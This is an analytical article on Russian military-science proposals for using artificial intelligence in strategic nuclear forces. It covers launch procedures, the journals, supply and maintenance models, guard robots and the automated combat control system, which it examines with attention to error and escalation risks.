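# Russian military-science writing on artificial intelligence in the command of strategic nuclear forces

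## Russian nuclear command and the journals that discuss it

Russia's strategic nuclear forces consist of land-based intercontinental missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers. Since about 2015, Russian officers and military researchers have published proposals for using artificial intelligence in these forces, for tasks ranging from supplying mobile missile units to judging the scale of an incoming attack. Many of the proposals concern the Strategic Rocket Forces (RVSN, from the Russian initials), which operate the land-based missiles. Most appeared in military journals that few people outside the Russian defence world read. Only some of the proposals would significantly affect how Russia might come to fire a nuclear weapon, and identifying them requires a rough understanding of how a launch order comes about.

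### From a detected launch to an order

The Russian government has never published the full procedure. Open descriptions by retired officers and outside specialists agree on the outline, though, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Satellites pick up the hot exhaust of a rising missile. Some minutes later, ground radars pick up the missile or its warheads in flight and compute where they will land. The satellites, the radars and their command posts make up the missile attack warning system, which the Space Forces run.
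2. The duty shift at the system's main command post (the officers on watch there) judges whether the signal is a real attack and passes a warning upward.
3. The warning reaches the General Staff, the president and the defence minister. The president, the minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a portable terminal, the "nuclear briefcase", close at hand.
4. The president decides, and the General Staff turns his decision into a coded order.
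5. The order goes out to missile units, submarines and bombers. To the land-based missiles it travels over the automated combat control system, which carries orders from the high command to the units and returns their reports. The duty shift at a missile regiment's command post verifies the order and carries it out.

Some details remain unclear, among them whether the president can release an order without the minister or the chief of the General Staff.

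Machines detect launches and transmit messages with little human involvement, but the judgement in between is less automated. Oleg Shakirov, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University who used to work at Moscow think tanks, surveyed the Russian literature in *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023). He quotes a Russian account of one detection in which the radars and command posts established that a launch had happened, but the personnel made "the final decision on the validity of the launch" after analysing the missile's parameters.

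If the president orders a launch while the enemy's missiles are still in flight, Russian missiles leave before the first warheads land. Russian officers call this an *otvetno-vstrechny udar* (literally "retaliatory-meeting strike"), usually known in English as launch on warning. If he waits until after the warheads land, the surviving forces fire in an *otvetny udar*, or retaliatory strike. Official policy allows both. Under the Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence, which Vladimir Putin signed in 2020 and revised in November 2024, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and one of the conditions for using them is reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies.

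Launch on warning depends on the warning data, because no explosion has yet confirmed the attack and leaders have only minutes to consider the data. Retaliation after impact depends on launchers that survive, which is why Russia puts missiles on trucks and in submarines, and on communications that still work despite blast damage and jamming. A proposal for faster analysis of radar data therefore mainly concerns launch on warning. A proposal for keeping a mobile regiment supplied and in contact is much less alarming and mainly concerns retaliation.

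For the case in which the leadership is dead or out of reach, the Soviet Union built a backup called Perimeter, which Western writers like to call the Dead Hand. Its command rockets fly over the country and broadcast the launch order by radio to whatever missiles remain. Popular accounts often make Perimeter a machine that decides by itself. Dmitry Stefanovich, a research fellow at IMEMO, the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for international relations, takes a more sober view in a 2019 essay for the Russian International Affairs Council. He treats the autonomous issue of launch orders as a theoretical possibility, writes that a human always remains in the chain, and prefers to regard Perimeter and its rockets as one more circuit of command. He gives no source for the point about the human, and outsiders have no way of checking it. He also thinks that Russia could fully automate a retaliatory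 strike if it wanted to. Pre-delegation to machines, meaning launch authority that a leader hands over in advance, might in his view return to the agenda if strategic stability collapsed quickly. (Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power has an incentive to strike first.)

### The journals and their standing

*Voennaya Mysl* (Military Thought), a Defence Ministry monthly dating from 1918, is the oldest and most authoritative of the journals. In Soviet times the ministry also produced a secret companion to it. Serving and retired officers write most of the articles and sign them with their ranks. The NATO Defense College cites an April 2021 article on the ground forces' part in strategic deterrence by General O.L. Salyukov, who then commanded those forces, and Colonel A.V. Shigin. It also cites an August 2020 article by two retired colonels, G.G. Vokin and M.I. Makarov,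 who propose a new class of "distance cybernetic weapons". Articles by a serving commander-in-chief and by retired officers proposing new weapons can thus appear within a few issues of each other, and the reader has to distinguish between them.

*Vestnik Akademii Voennykh Nauk* is the bulletin of the Academy of Military Sciences, a learned society founded in 1995. Retired generals and teachers at the military academies are prominent among its authors, and the chief of the General Staff has set out his views on future war at the society's yearly meetings.

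*Izvestiya RARAN* is the journal of a different academy, the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences (RARAN), and leans towards weapons engineering. An academician may sponsor an article in it, as V.I. Babenkov did for *Correlation of Personnel Training Needs with the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Babenkov, Bavula and Mukhitov, 2022). That paper lists affiliations with a logistics academy, a branch of the Naval Academy in Kaliningrad and the Baltic Fleet. RARAN also has close ties to the Defence Ministry. Vasily Burenok, its president at the time of Shakirov's survey, also headed the ministry's 46th Central Research Institute, and Shakirov ranks him among the most prominent Russian authors on military AI.

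*Vooruzhenie i Ekonomika* (Armament and Economics) is an online journal published by a society of defence economists. It mostly covers the cost and planning of weapons programmes, but it also publishes general essays. In one of these, *Artificial Intelligence*, Buravlev and Vetoshkin (2024) survey the definitions, history and methods of AI and conclude that it cannot replace the human mind and belongs where work is dangerous or wastes human effort.

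*Nauka i Voennaya Bezopasnost* (Science and Military Security) is the most modest of the five. The Omsk branch of the army's logistics academy publishes it, and it started only in 2015. (The Belarusian army has a journal of the same name.) It is part of the nuclear debate because of an article from that year in which A.V. Isayev and three colleagues modelled an automated supply system for mobile missile units.

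None of these journals issues doctrine, which in Russia means documents that the president or the defence minister approves: the Military Doctrine, the Basic Principles on deterrence, and the regulations and manuals beneath them, many of which are secret. The nearest equivalent for AI is an unpublished concept for its use in the armed forces, which, as *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) notes, the Defence Ministry adopted in 2022. Journal articles are arguments published under their writers' own names, and other officers are free to argue the opposite.

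Puranen and Kukkola studied Russian military periodicals from January 2014 to October 2024 and take the articles to reflect how Russian officers understand war and its future. But they warn that the debates "do not entirely align" with how the defence ministry and the forces prepare. In the years before 2022, theorists wrote about wars that information superiority would decide, with armed struggle losing its central place, while the ministry went on planning and developing weapons for high-tech limited wars and for nuclear deterrence. Russian terminology is also more varied and contested than that of China, where the army and party leadership fix an official concept of the current "form of warfare".

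An article in *Voennaya Mysl* is decent evidence that some officers, perhaps well-placed ones, think a system is worth building, but much weaker evidence that anyone has built it. The absence of a subject from open journals also proves little, because their contributors cannot describe classified systems.

Shakirov's survey is the most convenient introduction to this scattered writing for readers who do not know Russian. The European Leadership Network, a London think tank, commissioned it as one of four bibliographies on AI in nuclear decision-making; the others cover China, France and Britain. Shakirov draws mainly on military journals for early warning, command, and auxiliary functions such as supply, and mainly on international relations journals for strategic stability and arms control. He sees two expert communities behind this split, which "only occasionally overlap". The officers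 concentrate on military and technical matters, while the international relations authors treat the same problems as diplomatic and political ones. Karasev (2020), a senior researcher at IMEMO, is representative of the second community. He starts from the crisis of nuclear arms control and asks how information technology, including AI, affects strategic stability.

Stefanovich is one of the exceptions. He works at the same institute, but his essay is based on a Rocket Forces reference book, the Omsk article on supply, and a conference abstract about predicting when missile equipment will wear out.

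The gap probably weakens the work of both groups. Officers who know the control systems seldom ask how nervous a faster Russian system would make the Americans, and the people who do ask are unlikely to have seen the systems. Shakirov's survey is also selective, so where a Russian original is hard to get, readers depend on the passages he chose and on his rendering of them.

### What counts as artificial intelligence

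Shakirov complains that a lack of shared terminology complicates discussion within countries as well as between them, and he recommends that the nuclear powers extend their existing glossary of nuclear terms to AI. Russian officials do pay attention to terminology. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Russia began digitising military command by setting many standards, including standards for terms. For the nuclear forces, however, the most useful definition is an older one.

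It comes from the Strategic Rocket Forces' own encyclopaedia of 2009. In Stefanovich's translation, "artificial intelligence in military affairs" is the field of research in which "models, systems, and devices imitate human intellectual activity" in military matters, and the activity in question is perception and logical conclusion. The entry divides the research into three areas:

- knowledge-based systems, which store what specialists know and reason from it;
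- neurosystems, that is, neural networks, which learn patterns from examples;
- heuristic search, in which a program looks through a very large number of options and uses rules of thumb to skip the hopeless ones, as a chess program does.

The encyclopaedia then lists three applications of AI for the Rocket Forces. The first is decision support, meaning software that assembles information, forecasts results or proposes options for a person who decides. The second is "intelligent systems and weapons", chiefly missile guidance. The third is expert systems, which reason from rules written by specialists and do not learn from data. Stefanovich finds the encyclopaedia's definition of AI somewhat limited and closer to what people now call narrow AI. He also insists on distinguishing AI that helps a command post decide from onboard AI that steers a weapon, both of which are on the encyclopaedia's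 list.

By this definition, a program can be artificial intelligence even if it never learns anything. For example, a fault-finding program for a launcher might hold a few hundred rules such as "if the pressure falls while the valve reads closed, suspect the sensor". An advantage of this kind of program, called an expert system, is that it can show an officer how it reached its answer. This broad view of the field persisted after 2009. Fifteen years later, Buravlev and Vetoshkin still divide the field into a "semiotic" approach, which includes expert systems, knowledge bases and logical inference, and a "biological" one, which includes neural networks and evolutionary algorithms. They also describe hybrids in which a neural network generates the rules that an expert system applies.

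Stefanovich writes that elements of AI already support management decisions about the strategic nuclear forces. Under the encyclopaedia's definition of AI, this would be true even if those elements were fairly old rule-based software. "Intellectualisation", the Russian word for adding AI to existing control systems and weapons, is similarly broad and may refer to a neural network or to improved rule-based software.

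In Russian usage, an automated system (*avtomatizirovannaya*) needs a person at some step, while an automatic one (*avtomaticheskaya*) runs without one. The first word is in the name of nearly everything that Russian commanders use, since the general term for computer systems that help them plan, direct and monitor forces is "automated control system" (ASU). A radar that computes a trajectory unaided does that task automatically, but the warning process around it is automated, because the duty shift has to judge the result. English readers who take the words as synonyms can easily mistake a system for transmitting orders for a machine that fires missiles by itself. Russian usage is not always consistent either. Buravlev and Vetoshkin describe automation as the stage of technical progress at which *automatic* devices took over repetitive manual work, with people taking a minimal part.

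The distinction is also rather coarse, because a system counts as automated if a person has a step to perform, whatever the person does at that step. The term covers both a system in which an officer works through the radar data and one in which he presses a key because of an on-screen prompt.

### Soviet cybernetics

Much of this vocabulary is Soviet. Puranen and Kukkola trace Russian military science back to the Soviet habit of explaining changes in war by changes in technology, first mechanisation, then nuclear weapons, then information technology. Computers entered the discussion through cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The CIA (1964) devoted a 67-page report to Soviet AI research. Kirtchik (2023) asks in the subtitle of *Soviet scientific programme on AI*, a history of the civilian and academic side, whether a machine that cannot think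 can control, and an army would have been interested mainly in the question of control.

In 1969 the Defence Ministry's press published *Cybernetics and Warfare* by Viktor Bokarev, a colonel-engineer. According to Shakirov's summary, Bokarev wrote about modelling the human psyche and about the growing interaction between people and machines in war, and concluded that artificial reasoning would be feasible in the future despite many obstacles.

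*The Use of Mathematical Network Planning Methods in Military Affairs* (Pospelov, Zubkov and Barishpolets, 1978) is a secret article from early 1967 that the CIA obtained and translated; 1978 is the date of the translation. The three officers wrote it for the classified companion of *Voennaya Mysl*. Pospelov, a general, may well be the G. Pospelov who, according to Buravlev and Vetoshkin, led Soviet work on AI from 1974. The article maps a network of every task between detecting an enemy nuclear weapon and striking it: reporting the find, confirming it by further reconnaissance, assessing the weather and the state of one's own missile units, deciding, encoding the command and sending it. The model covers a front, a wartime group of armies with its own shorter-range missiles, and not the strategic forces.

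In ordinary network planning, each task has a known duration, and the longest chain of dependent tasks, the critical path, sets the total time. In combat, both the tasks and their durations vary, so the critical path can change from one run to the next. The paper therefore used many simulated runs with random values to estimate each task's "coefficient of criticality", the probability that the task lies on the critical path in any one run. The runs also give a distribution for the total time *T* from detection to strike. With data on the time *E* that the enemy needs to fire or drive away, one can calculate the probability that *T* is less than *E*. The paper called for radical change in the organisation of control if that probability was too low.

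Tasks with a high coefficient were the bottlenecks and the ones to automate. The authors also proposed testing rival designs on the same network, such as one large computer for a whole headquarters versus several small specialised ones, and calculating the cost of each unit of time saved. Their only field result, which involved no computer at the launch site, came from a group at the Military Artillery Academy. The group had charted the preparation of a missile system and found that 21 men could do the work of 29, and trials with the troops confirmed it.

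## Proposals for supply, maintenance, communications and guarding

In 2021 two Russian authors, Matvienko and Uvarov, sorted the possible uses of artificial intelligence in the Strategic Rocket Forces into eight classes of task. Shakirov's survey for the European Leadership Network gives the list in English. Most of it concerns the work of signals officers, engineers and guards. In the table below, the classes in the first column are Matvienko and Uvarov's, and the other columns are inferences from how software for such tasks ordinarily works.

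| Class of task | What the software would take in | What it would put out | Could an error reach a launch order? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Managing and optimising communication networks | Load, delay and losses on each link | A route for each message | Yes, by delaying or losing a genuine order |
| 2. Information security of automated systems | Network traffic, log-ins, changes to files | Alarms, blocks on suspicious connections | Yes, if it misses an intruder or cuts off a working terminal |
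| 3. Automated design of security systems and telecommunication networks | Maps, requirements, equipment lists, costs | A layout for engineers to check | Only through a design flaw that the engineers overlook |
| 4. Decision support, both day-to-day and in combat | Reports on Russian and enemy forces | Forecasts and options for a commander | Yes, and more directly than any other class |
| 5. Guarding fixed sites and the patrol routes of mobile launchers with drones and robots | Camera, radar and thermal images | Alarms, tracks of intruders, perhaps an aimed weapon | Not directly, though a false report of an attack could mislead commanders |
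| 6. Biometric authentication and analysis of behaviour | Faces, fingerprints, habits of movement or typing | Permission or refusal, warnings about a person | Yes, by locking out the duty shift or admitting an impostor |
| 7. Processing sensor signals to judge the reliability of weapons | Readings from equipment over months or years | Forecasts of future readings and faults | Not directly, but it could give a wrong count of usable missiles |
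| 8. Data input and pattern recognition | Speech, documents, images, signals | Text and labels for other programs | Depends on which program uses the labels |

Most of these errors would delay or block a genuine order, and few could produce a false one. The main exception is decision support in combat control, where a commander reads the software's output before he acts. Losing a genuine order would not start a war by accident, but it is still a serious failure for a deterrent force, because an enemy who expected it might be tempted to strike first.

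The first class, routing software, illustrates how an order could go missing. A routing program gives every link a weight, such as its delay or its rate of lost messages, and searches for the path with the lowest total weight. Reliable methods for that search have existed since the 1950s. Machine learning could forecast the weights, so that traffic moves off a link before jamming closes it. However, the most efficient route is not always the most robust. Suppose an order goes out over three independent channels, each of which works with probability 0.7. The chance that all three fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so the order gets through 97.3% of the time. Now suppose the software sends all three copies through the same fast relay, which works with probability 0.7 and is the only part that may fail. The order then gets through only 70% of the time, even though the network is faster on an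 ordinary day.

Security and biometric software can admit an impostor or shut out a legitimate officer, and a stricter setting makes the first error rarer but the second more common. A face recognition system that refuses one legitimate user in a hundred is good enough for an office door. If two officers at a launch control post must both pass it, at least one will be refused about 2% of the time, and probably more often if they are wearing protective masks. The duty shift would therefore need a manual bypass, which an impostor would try first.

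The eighth class, pattern recognition, is too broad to judge because it includes both programs that read supply forms into a database and programs that pick out warheads in radar data.

Shakirov accepts that states probably worry most about AI in command and control itself, but he recommends that the nuclear powers study how far AI in auxiliary systems could affect functions critical to nuclear command. The Russian work on supply is a useful case for such a study.

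### Supplying mobile missile units

Road-mobile missiles survive an attack only if the enemy does not know where they are. In a crisis the launchers leave their garrisons and disperse, along with command, communications and guard vehicles. All these vehicles need fuel and spare parts, and the crews need food and water. Someone has to collect reports of what each unit holds, work out what it will need, decide which depot sends what, and get the orders through.

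The system that Isayev, Filatov, Fyodorov and Grevtsov modelled in their 2015 article would do this work in wartime as well as in peacetime. Among its benefits Stefanovich lists better control, more stable communications under electronic warfare and a significant cut in the amount of information transmitted, but gives no numbers. The numbers come from Shakirov's survey, which attributes the proposal to the Peter the Great Military Academy, the Rocket Forces' own academy:

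- the management cycle becomes shorter by a factor of 1.9;
- information processing takes less time by an average factor of 2.8;
- decision-making takes less time by a factor of 1.3;
- an order is twice as likely to get through under nuclear attack or jamming.

These quantities show that the model has a repeating cycle with separate times for processing and deciding, and that it represents the delivery of an order as a probability. Stefanovich describes the gains as estimates and mentions no trial with a real regiment, so they are best read as projections from the model. All four gains depend on the model's assumptions about the older, slower procedure, and pessimistic assumptions would inflate them.

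The first three figures fit together in an interesting way. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a cycle takes 190 minutes and consists only of processing and deciding. Call the two times *P* and *D*. Before automation, *P* + *D* = 190. Afterwards the cycle takes 190 / 1.9 = 100 minutes, so *P* / 2.8 + *D* / 1.3 = 100. The solution is:

| Stage | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processing information | 112 minutes | 40 minutes |
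| Deciding | 78 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Whole cycle | 190 minutes | 100 minutes |

The human decision's share of the cycle grows from 41% to 60%, even though the officer now decides faster. Further work on processing would save little time, because the cycle would still last an hour even if processing were instant. Another large gain would have to come from the human decision.

This result depends on the assumption that there are only two stages. If a third stage takes 20 minutes and automation does not shorten it, such as waiting for reports to arrive, the same factors give 123 minutes of processing and 47 of deciding before automation, and 44 and 36 after. Processing then remains the longer part. In both cases, decision time rises relative to processing time by a factor of 2.8 / 1.3, or about 2.2, so the officer accounts for a larger share of the delay.

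This hardly matters for supply, where the decision may be about which depot sends diesel. It is less clear why the decision gets quicker. A factor of 1.3 means 23% less time. The software might save that time by laying out stocks and routes neatly, or the officer might save it by accepting a proposed plan without checking it (automation bias). Both would look the same in a model that measures only time.

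The fourth figure, a doubling of the probability that an order gets through, presumably refers to orders sent to a depot or transport unit, since it comes from a supply model. It does not imply that launch orders would become twice as likely to arrive. It also does not give the starting probability, which could be anything up to 0.5. If the probability rose from 0.4 to 0.8, an order sent in three independent attempts would get through 99% of the time. If it rose from 0.05 to 0.1, the order would get through only 27% of the time.

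The smaller volume of information may explain some of this gain. Suppose a message gets through only if all of its many packets arrive, and jamming destroys each packet independently. If the full message gets through with probability 0.25, a message half as long sent with the same radio gets through with probability 0.5, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Shorter transmissions also give an enemy less time to locate the transmitter.

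An error in such a system could leave a regiment without enough fuel to move, though it could not launch a missile. A country that expects to lose its mobile launchers has more reason to fire before the enemy's warheads land. The supply database would also be an attractive target for espionage, since anyone who knows where the fuel trucks are going can guess where the launchers are. Stefanovich makes the broader point that decision support for the nuclear forces makes hostile interference more consequential, whether it hits the tools themselves or the systems that supply their data. Falsifying stock figures might be an effective form of sabotage.

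### Predicting when components will wear out

The Rocket Forces have repeatedly extended the service lives of old missile systems, so their engineers need to know how much longer each component will last. In a 2018 abstract for an astronautics conference, Gaivoronsky, Kartunin and Voytsekhovsky described a neural-network model for predicting this. The Russian Academy of Sciences and the Bauman technical university in Moscow held the conference on 23–26 January, according to the Academy's programme, *XLII Academic Space Conference* (2018).

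Stefanovich is the main English-language source for what the model does. Shakirov's survey contains nearly the same sentence about it, so the two accounts do not confirm each other. The model determines which diagnostic features are significant and calculates a weight for each. A diagnostic feature is anything measurable that changes as equipment wears, such as vibration, temperature or the current that a motor draws. The title refers to a complex system with "uneven resource development". "Resource" evidently translates the Russian *resurs*, an engineering term for service life, and the phrase means that some parts use up their service lives faster than others.

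Another invented example shows why the weights matter. A compressor has run for 3,300 of its rated 11,000 hours, or 0.3 of the limit. Its motor current has drifted 0.3 of the way from its normal value to the value at which such machines fail, and its vibration has gone 0.9 of the way. With equal weights, the average wear is 0.5. If wear grows steadily with running time, the compressor will last 3,300 / 0.5 = 6,600 hours in total and has 3,300 left.

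Suppose records of earlier failures show that vibration is the best predictor, so it gets a weight of 0.6 and the other two get 0.2 each. The wear is now 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.66. The expected total falls to 5,000 hours, with only 1,700 left. Based on the hour counter alone, the estimate would have been 7,700 hours left. A neural network can combine the features in more complicated ways than a weighted average, but it learns similarly, by adjusting its weights until its predictions match the known outcomes for earlier machines.

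Matvienko and Uvarov's seventh class is closely related and, in Shakirov's account, involves "non-linear adaptive extrapolating filters". Such a filter estimates the true value behind noisy sensor readings and predicts how it will change. An adaptive filter corrects its own settings when a prediction is wrong, and a non-linear one can follow a process that speeds up, as wear often does shortly before a breakdown.

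The 2018 model was tested in a full-scale experiment, but on civilian air-conditioning equipment. According to Stefanovich, the experiment confirmed that the model is viable. This is reasonable for the procedure itself, because air conditioners have pumps, motors and valves, they are cheap, and an engineer can run them until they break and compare the result with the prediction. A successful test shows that the method can work with real sensors and find useful weights for at least one kind of machine. It may also work fairly well for the cooling and ventilation equipment that missile sites need.

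It shows much less about the missiles. A solid-fuel missile sits almost motionless for decades while its propellant slowly changes chemically and may crack. It has no running hours or vibration to measure, and some faults become visible only when someone fires it or cuts it open. The weights from an air conditioner are useless here, and the data to learn new ones are scarce. By a statistical rule of thumb, after *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 / *n*, at 95% confidence, so thirty successful test launches of an ageing missile would be compatible with a failure rate of about 10%.

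Stefanovich expects such tools to be very effective because so much of the equipment is old and its service life keeps being extended. Age makes good predictions more valuable but also harder, since each extension takes the missiles beyond the ages for which failure data exist, and neural networks are least reliable when extrapolating. Overly pessimistic predictions would waste money on early replacements, while overly optimistic ones would count missiles that no longer work as available for retaliation, and nobody might notice until a test launch.

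### Robots that guard missile sites

Guarding is the only task in this group for which hardware has appeared in public, and the only one in which a machine's mistake could directly kill someone.

In 2014 the Defence Ministry announced several versions of a robot for missile sites. Army Recognition (2014) reported plans to station a mobile robot, Taifun-M, at Yars and Topol-M sites, with several due at five sites by the end of that year. It would patrol, detect and destroy stationary or moving targets, and give fire support to human guards. Operators would control it over a secure wireless link, and an autonomous AI system would follow "in the future". That August, *Battle Robots to Guard Russian Missile Silos by 2020* (The Moscow Times, 2014) cited a ministry spokesman who gave 2020 as the deployment date and called the weapon a "remote-controlled firing system". The robots described in that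 report weighed 900 kilograms, carried a 12.7 mm machine gun and could fight for up to ten hours.

A stationary version passed military tests with the missile formation at Kozelsk, south of Moscow, according to a ministry announcement reported in Army Recognition's *Russian Strategic Missile Force has tested new armed silo robot* (2016). An operator controls it remotely. The War Zone's *Russia's Unmanned Missile Silo Sentry Is Right out of the Game "Contra"* describes a sentry gun for silo sites that rises out of what looks like a concrete cylinder. The article notes that Russia tends to call any weapon that nobody touches a robot, although a person operates this one with a joystick and trigger.

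Mobile launchers need a different kind of protection because their surroundings keep changing. They are escorted by the Typhoon-M, a crewed vehicle that shares its name, spelled differently, with the 2014 robot. According to Shakirov, Colonel General Sergey Karakayev, the commander of the Rocket Forces, has said that such systems use radar and optoelectronic sensors to detect sabotage groups. The vehicle also carries a small drone. The War Zone reports that the crew has to get out and launch it from a portable rail, which the manufacturer says takes about ten minutes to set up. This is fast enough for checking a route in advance but too slow for responding to an ambush.

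In www1.ru's *80-barrel machine gun complex for RSF positions protection* (2026), a war correspondent's video shows Dym-2, one of the newer weapons. It is a remotely controlled mount with eight blocks of ten 5.45 mm barrels, the calibre of the standard Russian army rifle. It covers 240 degrees horizontally and up to 75 degrees vertically, and mainly fires in volleys. Hitting people on the ground does not require 75 degrees of elevation, so drones are probably a target too. Shakirov notes a concern in the Russian literature that AI-enabled drones could attack nuclear forces or their command infrastructure.

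Shakirov places Dym-2 at launch sites for the Yars missile and the Avangard glide vehicle, with thermal cameras and both a human-controlled and an autonomous mode. In autonomous mode, the mount might only search for movement and alert an operator, might also track and aim while a person fires, or might fire by itself. The description of the system as remotely controlled fits the first two possibilities better but does not exclude the third. Shakirov also reports plans for turrets at sites of the new Sarmat missile that would use neural networks to recognise people and objects.

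Shakirov describes the use of neural networks to tell "friend or foe" as a critical area of research for these guard robots. This is much harder than recognising a person. Military aircraft identify each other with transponders, radios that answer a coded question. A guard's transponder may have a flat battery, and a civilian would not carry one, so a missing reply does not prove that someone is hostile. A network can learn to distinguish a man from a deer, and perhaps a rifle from a shovel, but more training on images would not help it tell a saboteur in a Russian uniform from a Russian guard, because the two look alike.

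The problem is worse because real attackers are rare. Suppose that a site's sensors detect 10,000 people in a year, one of whom is a saboteur, and that the software classifies 99% of people correctly. It will very probably flag the saboteur, but it will also flag about 100 harmless people. A gun that fired automatically on every alarm would shoot about 100 guards, technicians and passers-by for each attacker. The same software is tolerable if a person decides whether to fire, provided that the operator still looks carefully at the screen after a long run of false alarms.

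The operator, however, may have little more information than the software, namely a warm figure in a thermal image. At a silo, the best solution is probably for him to telephone the guardroom and ask whether a patrol is in that area, which requires no artificial intelligence. The problem is harder to solve for a launcher hidden in a forest. Radios or transponders that constantly report the guards' positions would help the operator avoid shooting them, but the signals could help an enemy find the missile.

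## Automated combat control and decision support for missile commanders

Russia's land-based missiles get their orders over the automated combat control system, so software that helps a missile commander has to take data from this system, feed plans into it, or both.

### What the combat control system carries

Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, writes that the Rocket Forces' central command post is in a bunker 30 metres under Vlasikha, a small town near Moscow. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.) Four identical shifts take turns on duty there, in constant contact with almost 6,000 officers on watch across the force.

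Much less is public about the messages themselves. One of the fuller accounts is a book chapter, *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, whose authors concede that there is almost no information about the Russian system. They rely largely on a 1995 book by the American analyst Bruce Blair. On their account, a launch goes roughly like this:

1. The president, as supreme commander, issues a preliminary command. It connects all the links of the system, so that they are ready to pass a launch order. Without this step, the system probably cannot transmit a launch order at all.
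2. The launch order follows. It contains a code that proves it is genuine, a code for the chosen plan, and the codes that release the weapons.
3. The order goes down the chain of command and, in parallel, over many backup channels. Relay stations pass it to submarines and bombers.

Under another Soviet safeguard, the supreme commander could send the order and the codes only after the warning system had transmitted a "missile attack" signal. For a first strike there would be no such signal, so officers at the central command post would have to generate it by hand, on the orders of both the supreme commander and the defence minister. Ryabikhin says that the code from the nuclear briefcases similarly takes effect only if it comes from at least two of the three terminals. Both accounts suggest that the president cannot act entirely alone, but the first mostly describes Soviet practice and Ryabikhin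 cites no source for the briefcase rule.

These locks are automation that makes a launch harder, but the same engineers also considered automation that would have made one easier. Perimeter's command rockets broadcast the launch order for 20 to 50 minutes, and silo missiles could respond to it without any action by the regiment's duty shift. In the original design, the command rockets would also have launched automatically if someone had activated the system in advance and no stop order had arrived within a set time. The chapter's authors believe that the Soviet Union never deployed this version, because of the danger that nobody would be able to stop the algorithm.

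The combat control system, known by its Russian abbreviation ASBU, also carries information upwards. In April 2011 a Rocket Forces spokesman, Colonel Vadim Koval, listed its functions for the news agency RIA Novosti, whose report is translated in the Russian Defense Policy blog post *RVSN's Fourth Generation ASBU Being Introduced*. The traditional functions are to transmit orders, gather reports and monitor the readiness of launchers. Koval also listed the rapid retargeting of missiles and the automated exchange of "employment plans", which presumably set out which missiles go to which targets.

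Without a report, a headquarters cannot tell whether its order was lost or only the reply. The safe course is to resend the order, and the launcher's equipment must then recognise the second copy as the same order. Fixed rules are enough for this.

### From the third generation to the fifth

The public record of the system's generations consists mainly of short official statements. Altair's *Nowy system dowodzenia RWSN* (2011) reported Koval's announcement to Polish readers on the day he made it. TASS carried a Defence Ministry statement in January 2014, and Interfax carried two more in *RVSN introduces fourth generation combat management system* (2015) and *RVSN to begin switching to automated combat control system in 2016* (2016).

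| Date | What officials announced |
| --- | --- |
| Late 2007 | The Rocket Forces are completing the introduction of the third generation. |
| April 2011 | Introduction of the fourth generation has begun. Orders can go straight to launchers, even under nuclear effects and jamming. |
| January 2014 | The Rocket Forces are adopting the fourth generation along with mobile Yars missiles. The fifth will follow from 2016. |
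| May 2015 | Modernisation has begun in the re-equipped units, with the fourth generation arriving alongside Yars. |
| March 2016 | Industry is testing the fifth generation, which sends orders digitally and contains only Russian electronics. Its first elements are due from that year. |

Three times in four years, officials presented the fourth generation as just getting under way. Koval presented direct orders to launchers as a feature of the fourth generation, while Ryabikhin lists the same feature under the fifth. Russian Defense Policy points out that the Rocket Forces' commander had described the third generation in much the same terms in 2007, and asks whether the fourth was new or a continuation of the earlier upgrade. A "generation" is probably a moderate upgrade, despite the name.

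Ryabikhin writes that the new system can provide "inflight targeting" for Topol-M, Yars and Bulava missiles, which would be a major advance if true. The official statements mention only prompt retargeting. A ballistic missile has little ability to change where its warheads fall once its engines burn out, a few minutes after launch. Changing targets in flight would also require a radio link to the missile, which an enemy could try to jam or imitate. Ryabikhin may mean fast retargeting before launch.

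Orders used to pass through the command posts of the army, the division and the regiment, and for mobile missiles the battalion. Sending them directly to launchers gives an enemy fewer places to interrupt them, but it also leaves fewer officers who might notice that something is wrong. Losing that check probably matters little, since nothing in the open descriptions indicates that those officers have any discretion over a valid order.

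Mescheryakov (2020), a cadet at the Rocket Forces' academy, draws a lesson from Syria in his conference abstract *Модель функционирования системы управления войсками и оружием*: precision weapons hit critical structures first, and these include control systems. He then combines analytical and statistical methods to model how such a system works, an approach similar to the Soviet officers' use of network planning in 1967.

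### Burenok on algorithms and learning

None of these functions is artificial intelligence by Vasily Burenok's standard. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink 2021) reviews his April 2021 article in *Voennaya Mysl*. Burenok complains that it has become fashionable to call any system with some simple programming "AI", and he thinks this confusion could lead developers away from real AI. He defines AI as a computer's ability to make decisions under considerable uncertainty, using incomplete information of different kinds, in a changing situation. In his view, AI differs from an automated control system mainly in that it adapts, teaches itself, and can even reprogram itself for situations its designers did not foresee.

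To resend an order, a fixed algorithm might use the rule "if a launcher does not reply within ten seconds, try the next channel on the list". A self-learning program would rank the channels using its record of past transmissions. After a year of exercises it might put the satellite link first, because that link had been the fastest and had never failed. But in a nuclear war the satellite link could be among the first to fail, and the engineer who wrote the fixed list may have put it last for that reason.

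Burenok's definition of AI is stricter than the one in the Rocket Forces' encyclopaedia, and some of the "elements of AI" that Stefanovich sees in nuclear decision support might not meet it.

Burenok, writing about the armed forces in general, considers it easier to write algorithms for a weapon than for the command of forces, because a weapon's task has clear limits. Combat situations do not repeat themselves, so it is practically impossible to write algorithms for every case. As a result, he says, automation of command is so far "only a tool for preparing the initial information" for the commander's decision. He would like AI to do more, and his list of possible uses includes producing control commands as the situation develops and forecasting what the enemy will do.

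The weak point in this argument is that a program which learns from experience also needs situations that roughly repeat. Conventional forces can collect data from real fighting, and the Russian army has had plenty since 2022. Nobody has data from a nuclear exchange between great powers, so a program for the Rocket Forces would have to learn from exercises and simulations, and would pick up their designers' assumptions about the Americans. Burenok seems aware of the general difficulty. His list of five unsolved problems includes accurately modelling how people reason from mixed information in war and training a system while it is in use.

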